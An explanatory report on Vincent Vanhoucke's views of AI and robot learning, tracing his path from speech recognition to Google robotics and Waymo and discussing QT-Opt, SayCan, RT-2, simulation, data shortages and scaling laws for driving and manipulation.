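# Vincent Vanhoucke on the pace of progress in AI and robot learning

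## Who is Vincent Vanhoucke, and where has he set out his views?

Vincent Vanhoucke is a machine-learning engineer who founded Google's robotics research team and later led robotics at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. Since June 2024 he has been a Distinguished Engineer at Waymo, a driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. He is best known for his work on robot learning, in which robots acquire skills from data or practice instead of hand-written instructions.

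Vanhoucke's articles, interviews and talks cover how quickly AI is advancing, why robots have trailed behind software, and the prospects for a general-purpose robot. Such a robot could do many different tasks in places not specially prepared for it. He turned to these questions after helping to bring neural networks into speech recognition and then computer vision.

### From speech to robots

Vanhoucke grew up in France, studied engineering at the École Centrale Paris and took a doctorate at Stanford. According to *Vincent Vanhoucke*, a profile on the organization-chart site The Org, he worked on speech recognition at Nuance Communications and on visual search at Like.com before he joined Google in October 2007.

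At Google, Vanhoucke led the team responsible for the quality of speech recognition in Voice Search. Speech recognisers then relied on Gaussian mixture models, statistical formulas for how the acoustic measurements of each speech sound tend to vary. These models had been the industry standard for 30 years, as Sak, Senior and colleagues noted in *Google voice search* (2015). In 2012 Google replaced them with deep neural networks, layered programs whose internal numbers adjust during training until the outputs match the examples. Jaitly, Nguyen and colleagues (2012), a team that included Vanhoucke, trained a neural system on 5,870 hours of recorded voice searches, and it beat the best Gaussian system on that material. Google Research's biography of him, *Vincent Vanhoucke*, describes the Voice Search system as the first large-scale deep-learning system to go into production.

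Vanhoucke wrote in *Speech Recognition and Deep Learning* (2012) that the combination of "large amounts of data, large-scale distributed computing and powerful machine learning algorithms" used in speech recognition could be applied to many other practical problems.

Vanhoucke then moved to vision at Google Brain, Google's deep-learning research group, where he led work on perception and helped build GoogLeNet, the network that won the 2014 ImageNet challenge. Entrants had to name the object in a photograph, and an answer counted as an error if the right label was not among the system's five best guesses. The winning error rate was 25.8% in 2011, 16.4% in 2012 and 11.7% in 2013. GoogLeNet lowered it to 6.66%, compared with 5.1% for a researcher who took the test himself. Within about four years, Vanhoucke had twice seen a general method, trained on enough data, overtake techniques that specialists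 had refined for much longer. This probably explains some of his confidence about robots, although the experience a robot needs cannot be downloaded as photographs can.

In 2017 he helped start the Conference on Robot Learning, when machine-learning researchers and roboticists mostly worked apart. The conference's site lists him as general co-chair with Ken Goldberg and Sergey Levine of the University of California, Berkeley (CoRL, 2017). The first meeting, at Google's campus in Mountain View, drew 350 researchers and 74 papers. In *A Summary of the First Conference on Robot Learning* (2017), Vanhoucke and Saldaña argued that robots working among people need far more awareness of their surroundings than industrial robots do, and must adapt as their goals and environment change. They called machine learning "a natural answer" to both needs. Vanhoucke later served as president of the foundation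 that organises the conference.

By early 2019 he was directing Google's robotics research, and by July 2023 he was head of robotics at Google DeepMind. A year later he moved to Waymo, switching from robots in kitchens and offices to driverless cars. He still considers this robotics. "Those are robots, but they're very social robots," he said of driverless cars on Google DeepMind's podcast, according to StationLM's transcript of the episode *Waymo* (2025). His later remarks on progress draw heavily on driving, and how far they apply to manipulation (grasping, moving and using objects) is a separate question.

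### From hand-written instructions to foundation models

Before learning methods, an engineer specified where a robot's arm should go, when its gripper should close, and which sensor reading should make it stop. This works well in a factory, where each part arrives in the same spot and people don't walk through. Hans Peter Brøndmo, who led a sister project at Alphabet, wrote in *Introducing the Everyday Robot Project* (2019) that most robots were still expensive specialist machines that experts operated in specially designed surroundings. He compared them to the mainframe computers of the 1960s and 1970s.

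Suppose a hand-programmed robot has to throw away an empty crisp packet. It needs the packet's position, a suitable grip, and a path to the bin. If someone drops the packet on the sofa instead of the table, the stored position is wrong. If the rubbish is a banana peel, the grip is wrong as well. An engineer can write a rule for each new case, but new cases come up in a home faster than anyone can write rules for them.

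Vanhoucke drew a similar contrast in an April 2019 talk reported by The Spoon (2019), a food-technology news site. A conventional feeding arm for disabled people scoops from a fixed area of a bowl and lifts the spoon to a fixed height, whereas an arm trained by deep learning can find food anywhere on the plate and bring it to the person's mouth.

In robot learning, engineers supply examples, often by teleoperation (a person steering the robot remotely), or let the robot practise and score the results, instead of programming each movement. Vanhoucke co-authored the 2018 paper on QT-Opt, a system that learned through practice. Robot arms made more than 580,000 attempts to grasp objects, and a neural network learned from camera images which next movement was most likely to lead to a successful grasp. The system used a new image after each small movement, so it could correct itself midway. It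 succeeded in 96% of its attempts to grasp objects that were not in its training. It also developed behaviours that nobody had programmed, such as nudging objects apart before picking one up and trying again after a slip.

That is a real advance over fixed coordinates, but it covers only part of the job with the packet, because a robot that can grasp almost anything still can't tell which things belong in the bin. Vanhoucke explained in *Speaking robot* (2023) that earlier systems needed separate training to identify rubbish, pick it up and throw it away. Covering every object, room and task that way would take billions of data points gathered first-hand, which he considered impractical.

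A foundation model supplies some of the missing knowledge. It is a large model that engineers train on broad data, such as web text and images, and then adapt to many tasks. The best-known kind is the large language model (LLM), which learns mainly by predicting text. A model trained on enough of the web has processed many mentions and pictures of wrappers, peelings and bins, none of which had to come from a robot.

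Google's robotics team used this knowledge in two ways. In PaLM-SayCan (2022), a language model proposed steps towards a goal, and the robot's trained skills determined which steps were feasible. RT-2 (2023) used a single vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes in images and an instruction and outputs robot movements.

Vanhoucke used throwing away rubbish as an example of what RT-2 changed. He wrote that the model could identify rubbish without specific training because the concept carried over from web data. He also pointed out that the concept is abstract. A bag of crisps becomes rubbish only after someone eats the contents, so no list of objects would capture it. The example is more an illustration than proof, and it comes from the head of the team in the article that launched the product. In the team's trials, RT-2 almost doubled its predecessor's success rate on unfamiliar tasks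 but still failed at more than a third of them.

Vanhoucke's work on cars uses the same idea. *Behind the Innovation* (2024) describes the Waymo Foundation Model, an architecture that combines Waymo's driving experience with the general knowledge in language and vision-language models. Vanhoucke explained on the DeepMind podcast that engineers transfer this knowledge to the car by first training a very large driving model in the cloud, where it can be slow and use a great deal of memory. They then use its answers to train a smaller model that runs on the car without an internet connection. His driving equivalent of the crisp packet example was a crash scene, which Google's Gemini model can recognise in a photograph although nobody trained it to do so.

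### The public record

Vanhoucke has talked about these subjects for years, but some sources preserve his words much more closely than others. These are the main sources, in date order.

- February 2019: an email interview with The Spoon ahead of its food-robotics conference. The answers are his own written words. They include his view that robots should "learn, as opposed to being programmed". The date, 24 February, comes from The Spoon's archive page *Articulate 2019* (2019). The site's report on his conference talk followed on 24 April; it is mostly a journalist's paraphrase.

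- August 2022: press quotations about PaLM-SayCan, for instance in SiliconANGLE (2022). An index page from Everyday Robots, the Alphabet project that supplied the robots, also lists articles under his name for 15 August and 12 December of that year, without their titles.

- Undated, probably late 2022 or early 2023: CSIS's *Helper Robots*, a podcast from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. He appeared with Kate Weber, who worked on technology policy at Google. The think tank's page has only a short description, which mentions PaLM-SayCan and common sense in robots.

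- 28 July 2023: the signed RT-2 article, *Speaking robot*, on Google's company blog. This is the fullest statement about robot learning under his own name among the sources listed here.

- 9 March 2024: Eye on AI's *How Is AI Helping Advance Robotics?* (2024), a 33-minute interview with Craig Smith, recorded while Vanhoucke still ran robotics at DeepMind. The listing consists of a description and chapter titles. They show that the two discussed RT-2, planning and the future of robotic control, but not what he concluded.

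- 26 February 2025: an episode of Unsupervised Learning (2025), a podcast from the investment firm Redpoint. It lasts 73 minutes, and roughly half of the chapters concern robotics beyond cars, including general robotics models, simulated against real data, and unanswered questions. That makes it potentially the most useful interview on the list. The wording, however, is available only at second hand, through a machine-made summary on TubeGraph, so the summary can indicate his position but cannot supply a quotation.

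- 2025: Vanhoucke's slides, *Foundation models for autonomous driving*, on a site of the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. The web address contains "2021", but the slides show a map of Waymo's 2025 road trips and cite research from 2025. They are terse, and the spoken commentary is missing. One slide describes the paths of vehicles as "sentences in a new language", which a model can learn to continue much as an LLM continues text.

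- Undated, but after he joined Waymo: Wing's *Waymo's Vincent Vanhoucke on Embedding AI into Physical Systems*, a question-and-answer piece that a venture-capital firm published for startup founders. It gives his answers at some length, including a distinction between how a system performs ordinarily and what happens when something goes wrong.

- 6 November 2025: the Google DeepMind podcast, with the mathematician Hannah Fry as host. The 49-minute conversation is almost entirely about driving. StationLM's transcript is the work of a machine and contains mishearings (DeepMind's Genie model appears as "Gini"), so quotations from it are close to what he said but may be off by a word.

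- January 2026: Automated's *Waymo's Vincent Vanhoucke on Embodied AI and Robotics*, an interview with Brian Heater for a trade association's podcast. The description promises a discussion of why scaling is harder than innovation and what makers of humanoid robots can learn from self-driving cars. Those phrases belong to the programme, and they may or may not be his.

The *Automated* listing also links to AI in Motion, a podcast that Vanhoucke hosts. This report does not draw on its episodes, the essays on his personal blog, or an interview he gave to TechCrunch in November 2023. Any opinion he gave only in those places is therefore missing, and the absence of a subject from the sources above is weak evidence that he never addressed it.

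For nearly all of this period he worked for the companies whose systems he described. The RT-2 article announced his own team's model on his employer's website. Alphabet owns both Waymo and Google DeepMind, which commissioned the November 2025 podcast, according to its credits. He knew these systems from the inside but had every reason to present them well, so his concessions deserve more weight than his enthusiasm. In the RT-2 article he wrote that "a tremendous amount of work" remained before robots could be helpful around people, and when Fry asked whether Waymo's cars had been in accidents, he replied that "we are not perfect".

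## How did foundation models change his view of robot learning?

Before language models were used in robotics, Vanhoucke expected robots to learn mainly from their own experience, real or simulated. In February 2019, he told The Spoon that perception had made "enormous progress" and that the remaining challenge was to connect it to action. A robot would have to learn how its movements affect the things around it, and how those effects relate to what its cameras show.

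He also expected this work to improve computer vision. He argued that animal eyes evolved to serve action, so human sight is very good at detecting motion and focusing on whatever we are handling. Computer vision systems had learned without acting on anything. Robots would link vision to action, and he expected vision to "improve dramatically as a result".

The Spoon also asked whether AI needs massive amounts of data. Vanhoucke answered that researchers had first explored what deep learning could do with plenty of data and were now trying to do the same "with a lot less". He said they could in most cases. For robots, he pointed to simulation and to techniques that let a system improve while it operates.

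### The price of one skill

*QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018), which describes a grasping system he had co-authored the year before, gives an idea of what "a lot less" meant in practice. Seven robot arms practised picking objects out of bins for about 800 robot hours over four months. At first a crude script chose the movements and succeeded 15–30% of the time. The learned controller took over once it succeeded 50% of the time. A program checked the camera image after each arm dropped whatever it was holding, so nobody had to label the results.

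The arms learned from a very sparse signal: 1 for a successful grasp, 0 for a failure, and a small penalty for each step taken. The difficulty is to work out which of the earlier movements deserve the credit. QT-Opt's neural network gives every possible movement a score, Q, and training pushes the scores towards this rule:

Q(s, a) = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Here s is the current situation, a is a movement, r is the immediate reward, and s′ is the next situation. The last term is the best score available from s′, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts later success. A movement that nudges a block clear of its neighbours gets no immediate reward, but it scores well if a good grasp usually follows. To choose a movement, the controller scored 64 random candidates, drew 64 more that resembled the best six, and picked from those.

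The system grasped unfamiliar objects 87% of the time after 580,000 attempts. Another 28,000 attempts, made with the latest version of the controller, raised this to 96%. An earlier Google method had reached 78% after 900,000 attempts, so Vanhoucke had some grounds for saying that less data could be enough.

Even so, the robots learned only one skill from all of this, on fixed arms above a bin. They could not have learned what a sponge is for from the 580,000 attempts. When one arm had to empty a bin of 28 objects in 30 attempts, its success rate fell to 76%, partly because the last few objects were small and often stuck in a corner. In a separate comparison, Kalashnikov and colleagues found that the controller succeeded 53% of the time with the camera image alone and 70% when they also supplied the gripper's state and height.

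### SayCan: plans from a language model

By 2022 Vanhoucke was looking to text for the knowledge people gain from experience. *Making robots more helpful with language* (Vanhoucke, 2022) starts from Moravec's paradox, the observation that the things people find easiest are the hardest to program into a robot. People can open doors and understand idioms because of a lifetime of experience, which a robot lacks. He presented PaLM-SayCan as a way of "tapping into the world knowledge encoded in the language model".

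A language model by itself is a poor planner for a robot, because it has no information about what the robot can do or what is in front of it. Told that someone has spilled a drink, it may suggest a vacuum cleaner. SayCan kept it to feasible suggestions. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, set out the procedure:

1. A person gives the robot an instruction in ordinary language.
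2. The robot has a fixed list of skills, each with a short description such as "find a sponge". The language model calculates how likely each description is as the next step of a plan. This is the skill's usefulness score.
3. A value function, which is the same kind of learned score as in QT-Opt, estimates from the camera image how likely the robot is to complete each skill from where it is now.
4. The program multiplies the two numbers, and the robot carries out the skill with the highest product.
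5. The program adds that step to the plan and starts again, until "done" comes out on top.

Multiplying makes sense if we assume that a failed skill contributes nothing and a completed one helps with a probability equal to its usefulness score. The product then estimates the chance that trying the skill will move the task forward.

Suppose someone says "I spilled my drink, can you help?" while the robot can see a can on the counter but no sponge. The numbers below are invented.

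| Skill | Usefulness | Chance of success now | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.050 |
| Find a sponge | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.315 |
| Pick up the can | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.080 |
| Open the drawer | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.030 |

Using the language model alone, the robot would try to pick up a sponge before finding one. Multiplying each skill's usefulness by its chance of success makes the robot look for a sponge first. When the sponge comes into view, the chance of picking it up might rise to 0.85. If the usefulness of picking it up is now 0.70, the product is 0.595, the highest score, and the robot does that next. The vacuum cleaner is never an option because it isn't on the list of skills.

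The team tested SayCan on 101 instructions. In a mock kitchen where the robot had trained, SayCan chose a valid plan for 84% of them and completed 74%. In a real office kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%. Without the value functions, the share of valid plans fell from 84% to 67%. When the researchers left out the language model and fed the instructions straight to the program that moved the arm, the robot completed none.

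Vanhoucke pointed out that replacing an older language model with PaLM raised the share of valid plans from 70% to 84% and of completed tasks from 61% to 74%, although nobody had improved the robot's skills. He wrote that a robot could get better "simply by enhancing the underlying language model". This was a new argument for him, and it meant that robotics could benefit from the money and effort going into chatbots.

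But task completion improved less than planning did. For the longest tasks, of which there were only 15, his article cited a 26-point improvement in planning, while the improvement in completed tasks, according to the paper, was 14 points. The gap was clearer in the 21 requests involving drawers. SayCan produced a valid plan for every one, but the robot completed only a third of them because its movements failed at some point in the sequence.

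The language model also did not reduce the work of training the skills themselves. Google's *Towards Helpful Robots* reports that the team collected 68,000 demonstrations with 10 robots over 11 months to train them, and added 12,000 successful runs that the robots had made on their own. Ahn and colleagues trained the value functions through practice in simulation, but they trained the movements by imitating human demonstrations, which worked better at that stage. Trial and error, which had been the whole method in 2018, was now used mostly to judge what was feasible.

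### RT-2: movements as text

SayCan still kept knowledge and movement in separate programs. The language model could choose "pick up the sponge" from a list, but what it had learned about sponges didn't affect how the arm moved. Vanhoucke's team removed that separation in two steps. Google DeepMind has since moved on from both systems to its Gemini Robotics models.

The first step was *RT-1* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2022), which trained a single network for many tasks. The training data were about 130,000 human demonstrations, recorded with 13 robots over 17 months. The network carried out more than 700 instructions with 97% success. It used fewer than 190 demonstrations per instruction on average, while QT-Opt used more than half a million attempts to learn one skill. This comparison slightly overstates RT-1's advantage, because a person had to steer every demonstration while QT-Opt's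 arms practised unattended, and because many of the 700 instructions are similar, such as picking up a can and picking up an apple.

For the second step, *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) started with large models that had already learned from web images and text, and trained them further on the RT-1 demonstrations. These models produce text in small units called tokens. The researchers wrote the robot's movements as text, so they didn't have to add new parts to the models for controlling a robot.

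*RT-2* (Chebotar and Yu, 2023) represents each movement as a string of eight numbers, such as "1 128 91 241 5 101 127 217". The first number shows whether to continue or stop. The next three give the change in the gripper's position, the following three its rotation, and the last how far it should open. The team divided the range of each quantity into 256 equal steps, so every value is a whole number that can serve as a token. Given a camera image and an instruction, the model outputs one string. The robot makes that small movement, then repeats the process with a new image. The largest version had 55 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), too many for a computer on the robot, so it ran in a data centre and produced one to three movements a second.

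The shared format lets one set of parameters handle both words and movements. For example, the demonstrations did not contain the instruction "put strawberry into the correct bowl". But the network had learned from web data to associate the word "strawberry" with the fruit's appearance and with other fruit. It had also learned from the demonstrations which arm movements "place" requires, given the positions of an object and a container. It can combine the two, so the robot puts the strawberry with the other fruit.

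Further training on robot data alone could erase some of what the model had learned from the web, so the researchers kept web examples in the mix, at about half the total for the largest version. In tests with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms, a 5-billion-parameter model with no web training succeeded 9% of the time. Starting from a web-trained model raised this to 42%, and keeping web data in the mix raised it to 44%, so most of the benefit at this size came from the web training that preceded any robot data. At 55 billion parameters, keeping web data in the mix made a larger difference, raising success from 52% to 63%.

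Brohan and colleagues built one version of RT-2 on PaLI-X, a vision-language model, and another on PaLM-E. The full evaluation took about 6,000 trials.

| Success rate in the RT-2 trials | RT-1 | RT-2 (PaLI-X) | RT-2 (PaLM-E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the robot's training data | 92% | 91% | 93% |
| Unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms, average | 32% | 62% | 62% |
| Hardest unfamiliar room, an office desk | 14% | 35% | 33% |
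| Instructions needing symbols, reasoning or recognition of people | 17% | 60% | 40% |

A model more than a thousand times larger than RT-1 did no better on tasks from the training data. It did better only in unfamiliar situations, where web knowledge ought to help. The last row covers instructions that needed a concept missing from the demonstrations, such as moving a banana near the sum of two plus one. Some of these remained hard, and the PaLI-X version had a 25% success rate on the arithmetic.

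One possible objection to the PaLM-E figures is that the model's earlier training included robot images that may have resembled the test scenes, though without any arm movements. But the PaLI-X version reached the same 62% average, so the main result doesn't depend on PaLM-E.

### New concepts, old movements

Almost all the tests of unfamiliar situations involved picking things up and putting them somewhere, so they did not show whether a robot can learn a new physical movement from the web. The RT-2 paper states plainly that web training did not enable the robot to perform new motions. It only let the robot apply the movements in its demonstrations to new objects and instructions.

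Those demonstrations covered seven skills, including picking up an object, knocking one over and opening a drawer. Outside that range, RT-2 struggled to grasp an object by a particular part such as a handle, wipe with a towel, use tools, or fold. In a separate tabletop pushing test, the robot went to the right object and then lost control of it. A pen rolled off the table, and a banana went off course because the arm touched it far from its centre of mass. The model had trained on pushing blocks, which don't roll or have an awkward balance.

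Brohan and colleagues attributed the lack of new motions to too little variety in the skills demonstrated, and suggested that robots might learn more from videos of people. Their experiments did not test that remedy.

This result changes how one should read the rubbish example in Vanhoucke's RT-2 article, where he wrote that the model had an idea of how to throw rubbish away "even though it's never been trained to take that action". That may well be true of the whole task, but the demonstrations included picking objects up and placing them in receptacles, and throwing away a crisp packet involves little else. The robot could use web data to identify the rubbish and movements it had already learned from the demonstrations to throw it away.

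The "small amount of robot training data" he described was small compared with the roughly one billion image-text pairs in the main web dataset, but 13 robots and the people steering them took 17 months to collect it.

### What changed and what stayed

Vanhoucke's view changed between the 2019 interview and the articles of 2022 and 2023, though he never says so in these texts. Some of the change may reflect the occasion, since the interview was about food robots and the articles launched language-based systems. But three differences are too large to be explained that way.

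The first change concerns common sense. In 2019 he wanted robots to learn people's goals and social preferences, but he didn't mention text or language models as a source. By August 2022 a language model supplied much of that background knowledge. He evidently remained interested in the subject, since it was a listed topic of his CSIS interview, published in March 2023.

He also came to favour a single model for both reasoning and movement. In 2022 he had praised SayCan for letting a language model and a set of robot skills check each other. Eleven months later he described systems that separated reasoning from movement as "playing an imperfect game of telephone", and he listed RT-2's use of one model for both as one of its main advantages. The evidence for this preference is weaker than it looks, because RT-2's trials compared it with RT-1 and other controllers but not directly with SayCan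 on long household tasks. The change also gave up a benefit of SayCan, which displayed the scores behind each choice, so an engineer could see why the robot had chosen a sponge, for example.

The third difference is the direction of influence between robotics and the rest of AI. In 2019, Vanhoucke thought that robots would improve computer vision by giving it a purpose. In 2023, he wrote that advances in AI were "cascading rapidly into robotics". RT-2 supports the later view, since its vision was already learned from web data and the robot data only taught it to act.

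Vanhoucke still believed that robots could manage with far less first-hand experience than the brute-force approach required, but his reason changed. In 2019 he expected simulation and more efficient learning to reduce the need for it. In 2023 he expected robots to draw instead on a huge body of data that other people had already produced for other purposes. This meant using far more data in total, even though the robot's share of it looked small.

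His view of hand-written instructions did not change. He complained in 2019 about robots that engineers had to program, and did so again in 2022, when he described industrial robots as "painstakingly coded for narrow tasks". His March 2024 interview with Eye on AI had chapters on reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method behind QT-Opt, and on world models, which predict how a scene will change. The chapter titles suggest, but do not prove, that he thought robot learning needed more than imitation and web data.

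Action also remained the hard part. In the RT-2 article he wrote that a robot has to recognise an apple in context, tell it from a red ball and, "most importantly, know how to pick it up". Web data helped RT-2 with the first two, but to learn the third it still relied on people steering robots around an office kitchen.

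## Why does he think robots trail software AI, and can data and scale close the gap?

Vanhoucke gave his fullest explanation in February 2025, on Unsupervised Learning. According to two machine-generated summaries on TubeGraph, he thought language models had given robots a good deal of common sense, but robots still lacked data on motion and physical skill, and the web has very little such data.

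### The ordinary case and the long tail

In the same interview, Vanhoucke compared robotics with self-driving. He distinguished the nominal case, the ordinary situations a system must handle, from the long tail, the many rare situations that remain once it can handle those. He said roboticists were still working on the nominal case. Many demonstrations showed a robot doing a single task, even if the surroundings varied, and he had yet to see a convincing generalist robot.

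Driverless cars had reached the long tail of rare events. A fleet that covers millions of miles regularly meets events that a human driver might see once in a lifetime, and Waymo has to prepare for them.

In his interview with Wing, he explained why the distinction matters, using the example of software that writes code. If a person checks the output, raising the share of right answers from 80% to 90% is a clear gain. If the code goes straight into a live product, "climbing from 80% to 90% performance is not the problem to solve", because the remaining errors cause the damage. A household robot working alone has nobody checking its actions either, so even a good generalist would still have to handle the long tail of rare cases.

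### Why simulation works for legs but not for hands

In 2019 Vanhoucke counted on simulation to make up for a shortage of data, but by 2025 he was more selective. TubeGraph reports that he considered it effective for walking and navigation, where the simulation-to-reality gap (the loss of performance when a skill learned in simulation is tried on a physical robot) is manageable. He saw more difficulty in using it for manipulation, because the quality of physical contact is hard to reproduce and building enough varied, realistic scenes is expensive. In his experience, running more physical robots was often faster.

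In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (2025), Ken Goldberg, the Berkeley roboticist who chaired the first Conference on Robot Learning with Vanhoucke, explains the physics behind the first obstacle. The contacts between a gripper and an object keep changing, materials bend slightly, and friction depends on microscopic variations in the surface. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. A robot can therefore learn the wrong grip from a simulation that looks perfect.

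Walking also involves contact, but it is more forgiving. Goldberg said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that if a four-legged robot tilts slightly, the same corrective movement usually works even when the pebbles underfoot are arranged differently. Flying a drone is easier still because the drone doesn't touch anything.

The aim in driving, as in flying, is to avoid contact. Waymo can take a recording of a risky scene and make it riskier, for example by adding a drunk driver, without modeling the friction between two surfaces in a hand. This probably explains why Vanhoucke relies heavily on simulation at Waymo but doubts its value for robot arms.

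### Collecting movements from people

The alternative is to record people, and TubeGraph lists several methods he discussed. In kinesthetic teaching, a person guides the robot's arm through the task by hand. In puppeteering, the robot copies the movements of a device the person holds. In teleoperation with gloves, the person's finger movements drive the robot's fingers.

All of these directly record what the robot's joints did, but they take a lot of human time. Goldberg said in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025) that eight hours of teleoperation yield eight hours of data.

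Vanhoucke hoped that robots would eventually learn by watching videos of people, which he called third-party imitation. YouTube has plenty of material, about 35,000 years of video by Goldberg's estimate. But a flat image does not give each finger's exact position in space, and Goldberg does not expect computer vision to recover it in the foreseeable future.

Vanhoucke's own concern was causality. A model trained on video learns which frames tend to follow which, but to act, a robot must know which movement made a cup rise and how the scene would have changed if the hand had moved differently. He thought that preparing the data better and building suitable assumptions into the models might solve this, and that it might not require a new kind of network.

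*EgoScale* (2026) gives this hope some support. It trained a model on first-person recordings of people using their hands, then adapted it to a robot. With more hours of human data, the model predicted human movements better and the robot performed dexterous tasks better, with no sign of diminishing returns within the range tested. This held even though the recordings were noisy and did not match the robot's tasks. It doesn't settle whether YouTube videos would work too, because the camera is often across the room and the hands are partly hidden.

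### Build the body first or the software first?

Vanhoucke described two routes to a general-purpose robot. A company can build the most capable humanoid possible and expect the skills to follow, or it can develop the intelligence on whatever robots are convenient and trust that the software will transfer to better hardware later.

He favoured starting with software, again because of data. According to TubeGraph, he thought teams progressed faster when they optimised for the speed of data collection, and that expensive, wobbly robots seriously hindered this. Karol Hausman of Physical Intelligence, which builds foundation models for robots, took a similar view in an interview with Sequoia Capital, saying that intelligence had always been the bottleneck in robotics.

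The plan fails if what a model learns on one robot is useless on another. A robot's body, or embodiment, determines what its cameras see and what a given command does. For example, the same instruction to turn a joint can move a long arm and a short arm to different places.

Vanhoucke said that RT-X had given him confidence in the software-first route. In the Open X-Embodiment project, according to The Robot Report, Google DeepMind pooled data from many institutions and robot bodies and trained single models on the mixture. If experience did not transfer between bodies, a specialist model trained for one particular robot would outperform a model trained on the mixture. The Cognitive Revolution's *Robotics Research Update, with Keerthana Gopalakrishnan and Ted Xiao of Google DeepMind* reports that a single RT-X model could outperform the specialists. The Robot Report says only that training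 across bodies improved transfer "in some settings".

That is enough to show that pooling data is worthwhile, but not that hardware improvements can be postponed. Goldberg said on 80,000 Hours that many robots have no sense of touch, and that the most promising touch sensors are bulky and wear down. If a task depends on feeling an object begin to slip, recordings from robots without touch lack the signal a model needs, however many robots contribute. Goldberg also considered the early results from pooled data "very preliminary" and objected to people using them to predict general-purpose robots within a year or so.

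### What more computing power does for driving

According to the second TubeGraph summary, Vanhoucke left open whether robotics models would follow scaling laws similar to those for language models, perhaps with different constants. A scaling law is a measured pattern in which a model's error falls predictably as computing power, model size and data grow. Such laws gave developers of language models the confidence to spend heavily on larger ones.

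He was more definite about driving. In a slide for the International Telecommunication Union, Vanhoucke stated that, given a good architecture, "performance scales with model size and data". The slide cites a study by 16 of his colleagues at Waymo and doesn't list him as an author.

*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) used about 447,000 hours of driving, rounded to 500,000 in the abstract. Human safety drivers were at the wheel throughout. The paper's model receives five seconds of history and predicts how up to eight road users will move over the next 11 seconds. It chooses each small movement from a fixed list, much as a language model chooses its next word. Its inputs are positions, speeds, road lines and traffic lights that other software has extracted, so the study covers prediction and planning but not vision.

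The team trained 84 models, with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters, on seven computing budgets. At each budget they compared small models trained on many examples with larger models trained on fewer, and found the mix with the lowest error. The lowest errors fell along a curve of this form:

L(C) = a · C^b + L∞

L is the prediction error, C is the computing power used in training, and a and b are measured constants, with b negative. L∞ is a floor on the error that no amount of computing power removes. The researchers included it because the curve was already flattening, and a plain power law fitted noticeably worse. They could not tell whether the floor reflects real unpredictability on the road or weaknesses in their data, such as overlapping examples. The slide's short version omits the floor, which matters to anyone who hopes scale alone will be enough.

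The best model size grew in proportion to C^0.63 and the best number of training examples in proportion to C^0.44. This is what those exponents imply:

| Computing power | Best model size | Best number of examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times more | 4.3 times larger | 2.8 times more |
| 100 times more | 18 times larger | 7.6 times more |

So if a model needed 447,000 hours of driving, a developer with ten times the computing power should collect about 1.2 million hours and make the model a little over four times larger. The two multiples in each row should multiply to roughly the increase in computing power, but they overshoot (4.3 × 2.8 is about 12) because both exponents are estimates. Within the team's reported margins, the tenfold figures could range from 3.5 to 5.1 for size and from 2.4 to 3.2 for data. The paper's summary, that model size should grow 1.5 times as fast as data, refers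 to the ratio of the exponents. Each doubling of the data goes with a model about 2.7 times larger.

Lower prediction error doesn't guarantee better driving, because a car's small mistakes put it in situations that the recorded driver never faced. Baniodeh and colleagues therefore let the models drive in 30-second simulations. A run failed if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver. Failures also fell along a power-law curve as training compute increased. Earlier researchers had often found little connection between prediction scores and simulated driving, but they compared different kinds of models, while this team changed only the scale. The test rewards resemblance to human driving in a simulator, so it is weaker evidence about safety on the road.

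This kind of data is also much easier to get for cars than for robot arms. Anyone who drives a car fitted with sensors produces a demonstration. The sensors also record other road users, and a vehicle's position, heading and speed capture most of what its driver did. Watching a hand reveals much less, because grip and pressure are invisible. Baniodeh and colleagues contrast the relative ease of collecting driving logs with the cost of demonstrations for manipulation. They had also begun to test whether the recorded movements of other road users could help train Waymo's own driver.

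### Do the same laws hold for manipulation?

Evidence since Vanhoucke's interview mostly suggests that data and scale can close the gap. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, cites an analysis of 327 papers in which robot performance generally improved as a power law in data, model size and compute, and did so faster than performance on language tasks. According to the survey, the exponents are uncertain because researchers usually estimate a robot's success rate from only tens or hundreds of trials. Nobody has yet established the best model size for a given compute budget in robotics, as the Waymo team did for driving, or found a dependable link between prediction error and success on a physical robot.

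*The Curse of Precision* (2026) reports that the failure rate fell as a power law of the amount of data in three tasks, which were inserting a peg, stacking blocks and rolling a ball. Under a power law, a robot can learn to handle ordinary cases with a manageable amount of data, but removing the rare failures can take far more. If, for illustration, the failure rate were inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data, going from 80% to 90% success would halve the failures and take four times as much data. Going from 80% to 99.9% would cut them 200-fold and take 40,000 times as much.

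Greater precision also requires more data. In the same experiments, the logarithm of the data needed rose linearly with 1/(P − c), where P measures how precise the task must be and c is a task-specific limit. The fraction grows without bound as P approaches c, so the last bit of accuracy can require more data than everything before it. This fits the contrast Vanhoucke and Goldberg draw between walking and handling objects.

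The kind of data matters as well as the amount. *Teach and Grow* (2026) notes that new objects and surroundings often help more than further examples of the same situation. *Choose What to Manipulate* (2026) describes training 76 versions of a robot controller to throw away rubbish and fetch drinks. The controllers got steadily better with unfamiliar objects as the training included more kinds of object, but each addition helped less than the one before.

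### How large is the shortage?

Goldberg accepts that data will eventually produce general-purpose robots, but he objects that collecting it will take a long time. He estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the material used to train a large vision-language model. In August 2025, the largest robot dataset he knew of contained about one year of data. At that rate, he wrote, a robot with a ChatGPT-sized dataset is 100,000 years away.

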